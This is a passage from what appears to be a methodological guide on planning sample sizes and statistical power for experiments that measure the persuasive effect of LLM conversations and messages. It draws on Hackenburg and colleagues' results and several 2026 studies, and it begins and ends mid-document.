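| Grok-3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 | 14.0 |

This table compares facts with all seven other instructions together, including the unsuccessful ones, which makes facts look better than a comparison with the basic prompt would. The number of added claims does not explain the order of the models, since Grok-3 added the most but gained less than GPT-4.5, which added far fewer.

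Only the result for GPT-4.5 is well established. Its gain from the facts instruction was 3.15 points larger than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o's, with an interval from 1.35 to 4.94. The second experiment found a similar difference of 2.53 points, but with only about 2,700 conversations, the interval was wider, from −0.84 to 5.91.

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the extra gain was 1.71 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 3.47. Hackenburg and colleagues call this result significant in their text, but their supplementary tables give a P-value of 0.056, which rises to 0.122 when they fill in the missing scores. The March version may well benefit more from facts than its predecessor did, but the evidence isn't conclusive. For Grok-3 the extra gain was 0.95 points, with an interval from −1.41 to 3.31, which is too wide to tell us much.

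Each comparison between two OpenAI models in the third experiment used more than 10,000 conversations, but the standard error was still about 0.9 points because each model used the facts instruction in only about 660 of them. For 80% power, one model's gain from the facts instruction would have to exceed the other's by about 2.5 points, which is more than the instruction's whole advantage over the basic prompt.

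A team that finds that a tactic has a small advantage on one model cannot assume the advantage will be small on the next. For example, a team that tested facts and evidence only on the 2024 version of GPT-4o would have seen a modest improvement. The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, so these figures may not hold for current models either.

### Differences between models, training methods and formats

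The next table lists the other comparisons in order of size. A reward model is trained to score replies, here by how persuasive they are likely to be. Open models are models that anyone can download and train further.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | Number on each side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: conversation or 200-word message | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) | 2,625 and 926 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 or August 2024 version | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) | 5,348 and 5,271 |
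| GPT-4o: conversation or 200-word message | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) | 6,686 and 1,503 |
| Open models: with or without a reward model | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | 9,647 and 9,690 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 17 models in all |
| Commercial models: with or without a reward model | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | 10,942 and 10,944 |
| With or without information about the participant | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | about 46,000 each |
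| Open models: with or without extra training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | 9,577 and 9,760 |

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tactic. In the first experiment, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, while the strongest moved them by more than 8. Few people would choose such a weak model for persuasion, so differences between commercial models are more useful for planning. In the third experiment, with no reward model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.3 points, Grok-3 by 2.7 and its predecessor by 3.2. The figure of 3.50 in the table also includes conversations with a reward model.

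Size does not explain these differences. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably took much more computation to train than GPT-4o, according to outside estimates, yet the March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either. The estimate of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation comes from a line fitted to all 17 models. The figure was 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25) among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, but only 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) among those that their developers trained for conversation.

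The team attributes the newer GPT-4o's gain to changes made after the main training run. This is plausible, since the two versions share a name and probably a size, but OpenAI has not published enough about them to confirm it. A developer's update can therefore change the effect by more than switching from the basic prompt to the best tactic does. An experimenter who runs one tactic in March and another in April may be comparing two versions of the model.

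Comparisons between models are also slightly less reliable than comparisons between tactics, because dropout varied more between models. In the first experiment, 10.6% of the people assigned to the smallest model left before giving a final score, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In the second, 4.9% of the people assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

#### Choosing replies with a reward model

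The team built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. During a chat, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training reached an estimated 15.9 points.

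Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. The estimated gain for commercial models was −0.08 points (interval from −1.05 to 0.88) in the second experiment and 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26) in the third, which had more than four times as many conversations. The two results are compatible, since the interval from the second experiment includes 0.80, but that experiment alone would have suggested that the method doesn't work on commercial models.

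#### Information about the participant

Personal information had a real but very small effect. Half of the persuasive conversations used it. At first they used only the person's initial rating and reasons, and later they also used details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and every way of using the information added less than one point.

Measuring this gain to within 0.2 points took all 91,000 conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts's much smaller experiment on tailored messages could not have distinguished a gain of 0.43 from no gain or a moderate loss.

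#### Conversations and written messages

The conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but the smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. The message had an effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, which supports 6 points as a starting estimate for single messages.

The conversation may have been more persuasive because it made more points, rather than because it was interactive. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while reading 200 words takes about one. A fairer test of interaction would compare the conversation with a text of similar length and content.

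The difference to expect between tactics also depends on the format. The team tested the eight instructions only in conversations, so their effect in written messages is unknown. If the differences shrink in proportion to the overall effect, the 2.3-point advantage of facts and evidence would be about 1.5 points in a 200-word message. It could be even smaller, because a message that short has no room for 20 claims.

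## Calculating how many participants are needed

The number of people an experiment needs depends mainly on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would change the decision the test informs. Halving that effect quadruples the number of people needed. A team that would act on a 2-point difference between two tactics needs about 2,450 people per tactic, and a team that would act on a 1-point difference needs about 9,800.

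The smallest effect of interest can be well below the effect a team expects. A team may expect a message to move readers by 6 points but still want to detect an effect of 2 points. If it recruits only enough people to detect 6 points, a nonsignificant result would be only weak evidence against an effect of 2 points.

### Ways to set the smallest effect of interest

One benchmark is how much existing human persuasion moves people. If an AI-written message about a politician moves people no more than an ordinary campaign advertisement, it may add little to what voters already face. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements moved candidate ratings by about 1.2 points out of 100, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,800 people per group. The benchmark has to concern the same kind of opinion as the study, because messages about policies move people several times as much as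 messages about politicians. It also doesn't account for cost. An AI system only as persuasive as a human writer could still do more harm if it can write to far more people.

A large audience can justify a much lower threshold. Suppose agreement with a policy follows a bell curve centred on 50, with an SD of 25. Raising everyone's agreement by 1 point moves 1.6% of people from below the midpoint to above it. That is 16 people in an audience of 1,000, but 160,000 in an audience of 10 million. If everyone in the larger audience voted in a referendum according to their side of the midpoint, the margin would change by 320,000 votes.

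On its own, this argument sets no lower limit, because any effect will change many minds if the audience is large enough. A team might worry about a message that changes 10,000 minds in an audience of 100 million. That is an effect of about 0.006 points, and detecting it would take about 250 million people per group, more than the whole audience.

The arithmetic also assumes that an effect measured in a survey would be just as large in real life. If, as in the earlier illustration, a quarter of the audience reads the message and half of the effect remains on voting day, the number falls from 160,000 people to 20,000.

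Allowing for such losses raises the smallest survey effect of interest, so the test needs fewer participants. If a team cares about a real average shift of half a point and assumes that an eighth of the survey effect survives in real life, it would look for 4 points in the survey, which takes only about 610 people per group. But if half of the survey effect survived, the team should have looked for 1 point. With 610 people per group, it would detect an effect that small only about one time in ten. When testing for a possible harm, it is safer to assume small losses unless field evidence points to large ones.

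A team can also set the threshold at a fraction of a known effect. For example, a quarter of the 9.4-point average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is 2.35 points, about the advantage of the facts-and-evidence prompt over the basic prompt. This method works on any answer scale, but the fraction is arbitrary unless the team can explain why a smaller change would not matter. If the known effect comes from a small pilot, its sampling error carries over into the threshold.

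Many teams work backwards from the number of people they can afford to recruit. *Bloom* (2025), an exploratory study of how LLMs can help people change their behaviour, had 54 participants. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference between conditions that it could detect with 80% power, was d = 0.78. On an attitude scale with an SD of 25, this would be 19.5 points, twice the effect of an average AI conversation. Readers can use this figure to judge how large an effect the study could have missed. But the figure depends on the sample and gives no reason to think that smaller effects are unimportant.

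It is better to check the budget after setting the threshold. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, paid their American participants $12 to $13 an hour. At $12, a 15-minute session costs $3 before any platform fee. Comparing two groups would then cost about $15,000 to detect a 2-point difference, $59,000 for 1 point and $235,000 for half a point. A team that cannot afford a study large enough for the threshold it has justified should keep that threshold and report what its smaller study can detect.

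### The sample-size formula

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people, which is SD × √(2/n). By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall short of that line by chance. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

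effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n per group = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × SD² / effect².

The terms have the following meanings:

- The factor of 2 is there because both groups contribute sampling error.
- z₁ is the number of standard errors an estimate needs to be significant, here 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.
- z₂ is the extra distance that provides the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%, which takes about a third more people.
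- SD is the spread of individual answers. If it is 30 points instead of 25, the experiment needs 44% more people.
- The effect is the smallest effect of interest, in the same units as the SD.

With an SD of 25 and 80% power, the formula reduces to about 9,800 divided by the square of the effect.

| True difference | d | People per group | A difference of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 points | 0.38 | 110 | AI conversation compared with no persuasion |
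| 5.77 points | 0.23 | 295 | AI-written message compared with reading nothing |
| 2 points | 0.08 | 2,450 | Facts and evidence compared with the basic prompt |
| 1.5 points | 0.06 | 4,360 | Two of the eight instructions picked at random |
| 1 point | 0.04 | 9,800 | Campaign advertisement's effect on a candidate's rating |
| 0.5 points | 0.02 | 39,000 | Giving the model information about the participant |

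The formula gives the number of participants needed for the analysis, so the team should recruit more to allow for dropout. If a fifth of recruits will leave or fail the attention checks, the team needs to recruit about 3,060 per group to end up with 2,450.

Adjusting for pre-treatment attitudes can reduce these numbers considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment, and with about 10,000 conversations per instruction they could detect a difference of 0.64 points, where the formula would give 1 point. Testing several tactics at once requires more participants, because correcting for multiple comparisons raises z₁.

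### Whether a tactic works better with one model than with another

Detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes about 4² = 16 times as many people, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large at the same sample size. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, stresses that the halved effect is an assumption, while the doubled standard error follows from the mathematics.

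The next table applies this to a tactic whose advantage averages 2 points across two models. Detecting that average takes about 4,900 people in total. The last column gives the total needed to detect the difference in the tactic's advantage between the models, with equal numbers in all four groups.

| Advantage with the first model | Advantage with the second model | Interaction | People needed in total |
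|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1 point | 78,500 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 19,600 |
| 4 points | 0 points | 4 points | 4,900 |

If the tactic works with one model and has no effect with the other, finding the interaction takes no more participants than finding the average advantage. If the advantage is only somewhat larger with one model, as in the first row, finding the interaction takes slightly more than the 76,977 participants in all three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues combined.

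Their third experiment allows a rough check on the assumption that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which implies that detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many participants. The gain from facts and evidence was larger than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.2 points for GPT-4.5, 1.7 for the March 2025 version and 1.0 for Grok-3. Comparing each difference with the average gain of the two models involved gives multipliers of about 5, 10 and 24. The last two are very uncertain because the differences are, but 16 looks like a reasonable default for planning.

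Ignoring the problem leads to exaggerated findings as well as missed ones. Gelman shows that an experiment with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and that the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. In the table's first row, a team with 4,900 people would usually miss the 1-point interaction. When it did get a significant result in the right direction, the estimate would average about 3.4 points, and readers might conclude that the tactic is dangerous with one model and harmless with the other.

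Other sources give different factors because they measure effect size differently. *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a factor of 4 when the interaction is half the main effect and 16 when it is a quarter, with both effects expressed as correlations. In a balanced experiment, an interaction equal to the main effect in points has half its correlation, so both methods give a factor of 4 for the middle row of the table.

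According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showing that an effect is 70% smaller in a second setting takes four times as many people per group as the study that found the effect in the first setting. The new study also has four groups instead of two, so it needs eight times as many people in total. If a tactic has a 2-point advantage on one model, showing that the advantage is 70% smaller on another would take about 40,000 people.

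### When to use simulation instead

The formula applies to a comparison of two equal groups with one answer per person and the same SD in each group. Persuasion experiments often don't meet these conditions. If 500 people each answer questions about four issues, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 answers contain about as much information on the average effect as 1,050 independent ones. A simple correction exists for that case. But when many people also answer exactly 0 or 100, dropout differs between groups, and messages vary in quality, simulation is easier than deriving a new formula.

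A simulation runs the planned experiment many times on invented data. *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* sets out a procedure that needs little mathematics. Adapted to a test of two tactics on two models, it runs as follows:

1. Write down the average expected in each of the four groups. Final agreement might be 60 and 62.5 for the two tactics with the first model, and 60 and 61.5 with the second.
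2. Choose the SD and the other features of the data, such as the dropout rate and the correlation between answers before and after exposure.
3. Have a computer generate answers for the planned number of people.
4. Analyse them exactly as the team will analyse the real data, and record whether the interaction is significant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.
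6. Repeat the whole procedure with other sample sizes and with less favourable assumptions.

Running the simulation with no true effect is also useful. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means the planned analysis understates the standard error.

Running more simulated studies makes the power estimate more precise. With 1,000 simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* uses 20 batches of 100, which is enough for a demonstration. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran 10,000.

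Running a simulation more times does not correct a wrong assumption about the effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used a simulation to plan a comparison of human and AI outreach, each meant either to inform or to persuade. The assumed averages came from a pretest, where AI and human outreach differed by 0.35 points for informing and 0.75 for persuading, an interaction of 0.40. With 450 people in each of the four groups, the simulation gave 90% power to detect that interaction. The stated SD of 1.2 would give 94%, and an SD of about 1.3 fits the reported figures better. This discrepancy matters less than the uncertainty about the effect, because power at that SD would be only 37% if the true interaction were 0.20.

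*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used its pilot of 57 people more carefully. The team fitted a statistical model to the pilot data but sensibly replaced the estimated effects with target values before simulating samples of 100 to 500 people, since an estimate from 57 people could be far from the truth. The targets were still large. If the model was logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the target of 0.8 for the AI's confidence would more than double the odds that a person adopts the AI's answer. The team chose 300 participants, which may be too few to detect a smaller effect.

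### How three studies from 2026 justified their samples

DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for an effect of d = 0.15. Two other teams expressed the expected effect as Cohen's f, the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) assumed f = 0.16 in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, and Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) assumed f = 0.20 in *The AI's Poker Face*.

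With two equal groups, f is half of d, so f = 0.20 means a gap of 0.4 SDs, or 10 points if the SD is 25. With more groups, the same f can describe different results. In a study with four groups, f = 0.20 could mean that two groups score 10 points higher than the other two. It could also mean a gap of 14 points between the highest and lowest groups, with the other two halfway between. The table gives the smallest possible gap between the highest and lowest groups.

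| Study | Assumed effect | Gap in points if the SD is 25 | Planned power | Planned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | d = 0.15 | 3.75 | 90% | 500 in each of four groups |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | f = 0.16 | 8 | 95% | 731 in five groups |
| Frantzi and colleagues | f = 0.20 | 10 | 80% | 277 in four groups |

The last two assumptions are close to the 9.4-point effect of a whole conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Even the first is about as large as the 3.8-point gap between the best and worst of their eight instructions. All three are too large to use when planning a test that compares tactics, where a difference of 1.5 points is typical.

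#### A quarter of a pilot effect

DiGiuseppe and Robison studied whether chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased. Participants who held a common economic misconception discussed it with GPT-4.1, and some first read a warning that the chatbot favoured the opposing party. In a pilot, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.91 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The team chose a quarter of that fall as its smallest effect of interest, reasoning that a chatbot that lost a quarter of its persuasive effect would still be very persuasive. The same reasoning could justify a loss of 10% or 40%, and the team admits that it has "no scientific justification for this number".

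The pilot's SD was 1.43, or 36 points on a 0–100 scale, so d = 0.15 corresponded to 5.4 points in this study. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), or 8.6 points, well above the target. But the size of the original effect is uncertain because everyone talked to the chatbot and only people who agreed with the misconception took part. Some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation.

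The calculation also assumed that background information, mainly pre-treatment attitudes, would explain 50% of the variation in final answers, but the team's full statistical model explained only 16%. With 2,144 people analysed, the power to detect d = 0.15 was therefore about 76% instead of 90%. The study succeeded because the warning had a larger effect than the calculation assumed. Even if the 50% assumption had held, a study comparing tactics with the same 500 people per group would have had 54% power to detect a 2.3-point difference and 27% power to detect a 1.5-point difference, given an SD of 25.

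*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosing persuasive intent makes a chatbot less persuasive. It made similar assumptions but left more room for error. It planned for d = 0.20, or 5 points with an SD of 25, and assumed that initial answers would explain 45% of the variation. With 1,500 participants, the calculated power was 97.8%. The team also set equivalence bounds in advance so that it could interpret a result close to zero.

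#### An effect borrowed from another study

Dalmiere and colleagues tested whether successive stages of training make a small open model more persuasive. Their pilot had fewer than ten people per condition, so they took the expected effect from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without such information. The standard conversion from odds to d gives

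d = ln(1.812) × √3/π ≈ 0.33,

which the team then converted to f = 0.16. The arithmetic is correct, but the borrowed effect compares a well-informed AI with a human. There is little reason to expect the same difference between two versions of one model.

The 95% power also applies only to detecting some difference among the five groups. The hypotheses were about specific pairs of groups, and with 146 people per group, a comparison of two groups has about 80% power to detect d = 0.33. The team eventually analysed 835 people. Training on persuasive arguments added d = 0.30, which was significant, and a further stage of training on preferred arguments added 0.03. The interval around the second estimate is about ±0.2, so the study could easily have missed a gain of the size that matters in tactic comparisons.

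The number of points these values of d represent depends on how the SD is calculated. With an SD of 25, d = 0.30 would be 7.5 points. The raw difference in the study was 0.076 on the attitude scale, which is only 1.9 points out of 100 if that scale ran from 1 to 5, like the study's measure of political orientation. The d was larger than this difference would suggest because the team averaged each person's change over ten issues, and that average varies much less between people than a single answer does. A value of d from one study is therefore a poor guide for another unless both calculate the SD from the same kind of answer.

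#### A conventional "small-to-medium" effect

Frantzi and colleagues had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They described f = 0.20 as a small-to-medium effect. Such labels come from general conventions in psychology. Converted to points, an effect of this size is at least as large as the average effect of a political conversation with an LLM.

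The final analysis included 616 people, many more than planned. On a 0–100 scale, the model moved opinion by 9.6 points when told to argue that feminism has not gone far enough and by 3.8 when told to argue the opposite. It also moved opinion 3.7 points towards "not far enough" when it had no instructions to take a side.

The published standard errors imply that with the planned 277 people, the 9.6-point effect would almost certainly have been significant. If the two smaller effects are as large as estimated, the power to detect them would have been only 56% and 42%, even with adjustment for pre-treatment opinions. The effect with 42% power is the study's evidence that GPT-4o influences people without being told to.

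The team had planned to recruit 325 people to allow for losses of about 15%, but 29% of those who passed the first attention check were not included in the final analysis. At that rate, 325 recruits would have left about 230 people to analyze.

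## Getting more precision from each participant

Asking people for their opinion before they see a message is usually the cheapest way to make a persuasion experiment more precise. If their answers before and after the message correlate at r, the experiment needs only 1 − r² times as many people. At r = 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 880 people per group instead of 2,450.

The saving is possible because most of the spread in final answers has nothing to do with the experiment. Someone who strongly opposes a policy at the start will probably still oppose it at the end, whichever tactic the computer assigns. A regression can use each person's initial answer to predict the final one, then compare the groups on the part it could not predict. The spread of that remaining part is the residual SD:

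residual SD = SD × √(1 − r²).

With an SD of 25 points and r = 0.8, the residual SD is 15 points. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the SD, so using the residual SD multiplies it by 1 − r², here 0.36.

Some teams subtract the initial answer from the final one and compare the average changes. This is less efficient than regression, because the variance of a change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single answer. At r = 0.8, the experiment needs 40% of the original sample, compared with 36% for regression. At r = 0.4, it needs 120%, which is more than it would need if the team used regression or ignored the initial answers altogether.

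The correlation can be much lower than a team expects, as it was for DiGiuseppe and Robison. Everyone in their sample agreed with a misconception at the start, so the initial answers were probably too similar to predict much. Adding other background variables to the model barely helped.

### Whether asking first changes the effect

People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, which would shrink the measured effect. They may also guess what the study is about and try to please the researchers, which could inflate it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies. Repeating questions tended not to change the results, and it made them substantially more precise.

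In a larger test, asking first did shrink the effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six short political experiments on each of three samples, totaling 13,163 Americans, all of whom took part in all six. For each person, the computer chose two experiments that measured the opinion once and four that measured it twice. The effect was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and 20% smaller on average (interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the three experiments that asked the same question before and after exposure, as a persuasion test does, the average reduction was 21%.

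Shrinkage of this size cancels part of the saving. The last column of the table is for the case where a true 2-point difference shows up as 1.6 points.

| Correlation between initial and final answers | People per group if asking first doesn't change the effect | People per group if it shrinks the effect by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 2,450 | – |
| 0.4 | 2,060 | 3,220 |
| 0.6 | 1,570 | 2,450 |
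| 0.8 | 880 | 1,380 |
| 0.9 | 470 | 730 |

If asking the outcome question beforehand shrinks the measured effect by 20%, it improves power only when the correlation between the before and after answers is above 0.6. The correlation will usually be that high. In the three before-and-after experiments, the initial question cut the standard error by about 41% in AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members the organisers recruit at random, and by about 45% on Prolific and 32% on Lucid, which are both commercial panels. These reductions correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.83 and 0.73.

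Jordan and colleagues therefore still recommend asking first in most cases. The abstract of a revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it slightly more cautiously, for many applications. The main exceptions are very sensitive topics and large studies that must measure the exact size of an effect. In a simulation with a true effect of d = 0.20, the two designs gave about equally accurate estimates with 1,600 people. In a larger study, the shrinkage would matter more than the gain in precision.

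The shrinkage also matters for a safety test. If asking first reduces the measured effect by a fifth, a team that wants to show that a tactic moves people by less than 2 points should require an upper limit of 1.6 points. But the 20% estimate comes from tests of brief facts, party cues and wording changes, and may not apply to a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot.

Putting more survey content between the two questions did not reduce the problem. Each extra item made the measured effect about 1% smaller, although people with a longer gap had also taken part in more of the other experiments in between. A team with a short survey can safely ask the initial question just before the exposure.

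### Working backwards from a published interval

A planner does not have to guess r, because a published confidence interval and the group sizes together reveal the residual SD. The effect of giving the model personal information was 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so

standard error = (0.64 − 0.22) / 3.92 ≈ 0.107 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues had about 46,000 conversations with personal information and as many without. Rearranging the formula for the standard error of a difference then gives

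residual SD = 0.107 / √(2/46,000) ≈ 16 points.

Because the published limits are rounded, the residual SD could be anywhere from about 15.8 to 16.7. Other comparisons from the same experiments give similar results. Among open models, the interval for the gain from the reward model was 1.89 to 2.75, with 9,647 and 9,690 conversations in the two groups, which implies a residual SD of 15.3. The same comparison among commercial models implies 15.9.

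With a residual SD of 16, detecting a 2-point difference between two tactics takes about 1,000 people per tactic. A 1.5-point difference takes 1,780, and a 1-point difference takes 4,010. These figures already include the precision gained from initial answers, so multiplying them by 1 − r² would count that gain twice. They also need no correction for any shrinkage in the effect from asking for initial answers, provided the expected effect comes from the same experiments, which all asked for them.

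The residual SD of 16 points applies to the average of three questions that British adults on Prolific answered twice in one session. It will probably be larger if a team asks only one question or waits a week before asking again.

### Longer scales and issues with room to move

Averaging several questions about the same opinion removes some of the random error in each answer. If any two of k questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

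[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

times the variance of one question. With three questions and ρ = 0.6, this is 73%. The average is also easier to predict from the initial answers, because both measurements contain less error.

Together these two gains can be large. Suppose people's underlying opinions are stable apart from the effect of the message, and their answers to the three questions differ only through random error. If one question has a before-and-after correlation of 0.6, the average of three has a correlation of 0.82. If a single answer has an SD of 25 points, averaging reduces the residual SD from 20 points to 12.3, and the sample needed to detect a 2-point effect falls from about 1,570 per group to 590. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a person's answers to different questions also differ for stable reasons.

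The extra questions take time, and averaging them can dilute an effect that appears on only one of them. If a message convinces people that a policy would have good consequences but does not make them support it, a 3-point shift on one of three questions becomes a 1-point shift in the average.

The choice of issue also affects precision, because participants who already rate a policy 100 out of 100 cannot move up. If 30% of participants start there, the measured effect is 30% smaller than it would be among the others. Choosing policies with moderate public support avoids this, but the results may overstate the tactic's effect on issues where opinion is already lopsided.

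A team could instead exclude the people at the ceiling. This raises the average effect but makes the initial answers more alike, which lowers the correlation, as probably happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. The result then also applies only to the people who remain.

### Several issues per person

A participant who has already passed screening and answered the background questions can have a second conversation, on another issue and with another tactic, at little extra cost. Comparing two tactics within the same person also removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high scores.

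The danger is carry-over, which is any influence of the first exposure on the answers after the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a design in which half of the participants get treatment A and then B, and the other half get B and then A. They show that the estimated effect, averaged over both rounds, equals the true effect plus half of the difference in carry-over between the two orders. Carry-over therefore does not bias this estimate if it is equally strong, on average, in both orders.

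For example, suppose facts persuade people by 2 points more than stories do. A first conversation using facts also makes people trust the chatbot more, which adds 1 point to the effect of the next conversation, while a first conversation using stories doesn't. In the second round, everyone who hears stories has already heard facts, so the advantage of facts looks like only 1 point. Averaging the two rounds gives 1.5 points.

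Many researchers test for carry-over and use both rounds if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable, because the carry-over test usually has less power than the test of the treatment. They used data from one of the studies by Clifford and colleagues, in which 453 people rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The effect of the wording was 0.278 points. Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the wordings in one of the two orders. This reduced the estimated effect by 0.10 points, more than a third, but the test still found no significant carry-over.

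The gain in precision can make this risk acceptable. In the original data, using both rounds gave a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.070 for the first round alone. A team that asked each person only once would have needed more than four times as many people for the same precision.

Liu and Zhang recommend arguing in advance that carry-over should be about equal, then reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. If both rounds together show a 2-point advantage with a standard error of 0.5, the result stays significant unless the difference in carry-over exceeds about 2 points. They also recommend clustering the standard errors by person, which treats people rather than individual answers as independent. If the order of the tactics is random, the first round is a valid experiment on its own, so the team can always report it separately.

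### An empty control or an unrelated chat

A control group that chats about an unrelated topic gives a cleaner comparison with persuasion than one that doesn't chat, but it costs more. At $12 an hour, a five-minute survey costs $1 per person, and adding a nine-minute conversation raises this to $2.80. One treatment participant and one control participant together cost $5.60 if both chat and $3.80 if only the treatment participant does. Leaving out the control chat therefore cuts the cost of a given precision by about a third. Recruiting 1.7 control participants for each person who chats would save another 6%.

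The cheaper design is riskier when many participants drop out. A nine-minute conversation gives them more opportunity to quit than a blank page does, so the two groups may no longer be comparable by the final question.

The control group adds nothing to a direct comparison of two tactics, and Hackenburg and colleagues left it out of theirs. A team that mainly wants to rank tactics can keep the control group small and spend the money on participants who are exposed to persuasion. The team still needs some control participants to find out whether any of the tactics worked.

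### Inattention and dropout

People who do not read the message cannot respond to it. If they make up a share c of the sample, the average effect is multiplied by 1 − c, and the sample must be 1/(1 − c)² times as large to keep the same power. The table applies this to a 2-point difference and a residual SD of 16.

| Share who cannot respond | Measured difference | Increase in sample size | People per group |
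|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | – | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 1.23 times | 1,240 |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 1.56 times | 1,570 |
| 30% | 1.4 points | 2.04 times | 2,050 |

Excluding inattentive participants requires fewer recruits than enlarging the sample to compensate for them. If a team could identify and exclude the inattentive 20%, it would need to recruit only 1.25 times as many people as it would if everyone paid attention. The attention checks should come before random assignment, because exposure to the tactic may affect who passes a later check, and the people remaining in each group would then differ in more than the tactic.

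Participants' attention varies greatly between panels. Jordan and colleagues excluded people who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed about 12% of their Lucid sample and less than 1% of their Prolific sample. Even after these exclusions, the initial question improved precision less on Lucid than on Prolific. Inattention reduces the effect, and it also weakens the correlation between initial and later answers because careless answers are hard to predict from earlier ones.

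Random dropout reduces power only slightly, since losing 5% of participants makes the sample just 5% smaller. The greater risk is bias. Suppose one tactic drives away 5% of its participants and another drives away 2%, and those who leave would have scored 20 points lower than people with the same initial opinion who stay. The averages among those who remain are too high by 1 point and 0.4 points, which gives the first tactic a false advantage of 0.6 points. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

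Extra questions before exposure may also drive people away. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains from repeated measurement assume that the design does not reduce the sample. For a single initial question, the loss would have to be very large to cancel the gain. At r = 0.8 and with 20% shrinkage, asking the question first still gives more power unless the team loses over 40% of its participants as a result.

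### Answers written by AI agents

Participants on paid panels can now have an AI system fill in the survey for them. DiGiuseppe and Robison screened for this in two ways in their experiment, run in December 2025 and January 2026. They ended the survey for anyone who reported being an AI agent. At the end, they offered an optional programming task that most people would skip, and excluded anyone who completed it in under seven seconds.

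Both screens are more likely to miss an agent instructed to pass as human, which could deny being an AI and skip the programming task. The number of cases the screens remove is therefore a poor guide to how many agents took part. A team could measure what share of agents the screens catch by sending its own agents through the survey. If it has no reliable estimate of how many answers in its panel come from AI, it can repeat its calculations with shares of, for example, 5%, 10% and 20%.

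The formula for inattentive people may be badly wrong for AI agents, because an agent can respond to persuasion. If agents make up a share c of the sample, the measured effect is

(1 − c) × effect on people + c × effect on agents.

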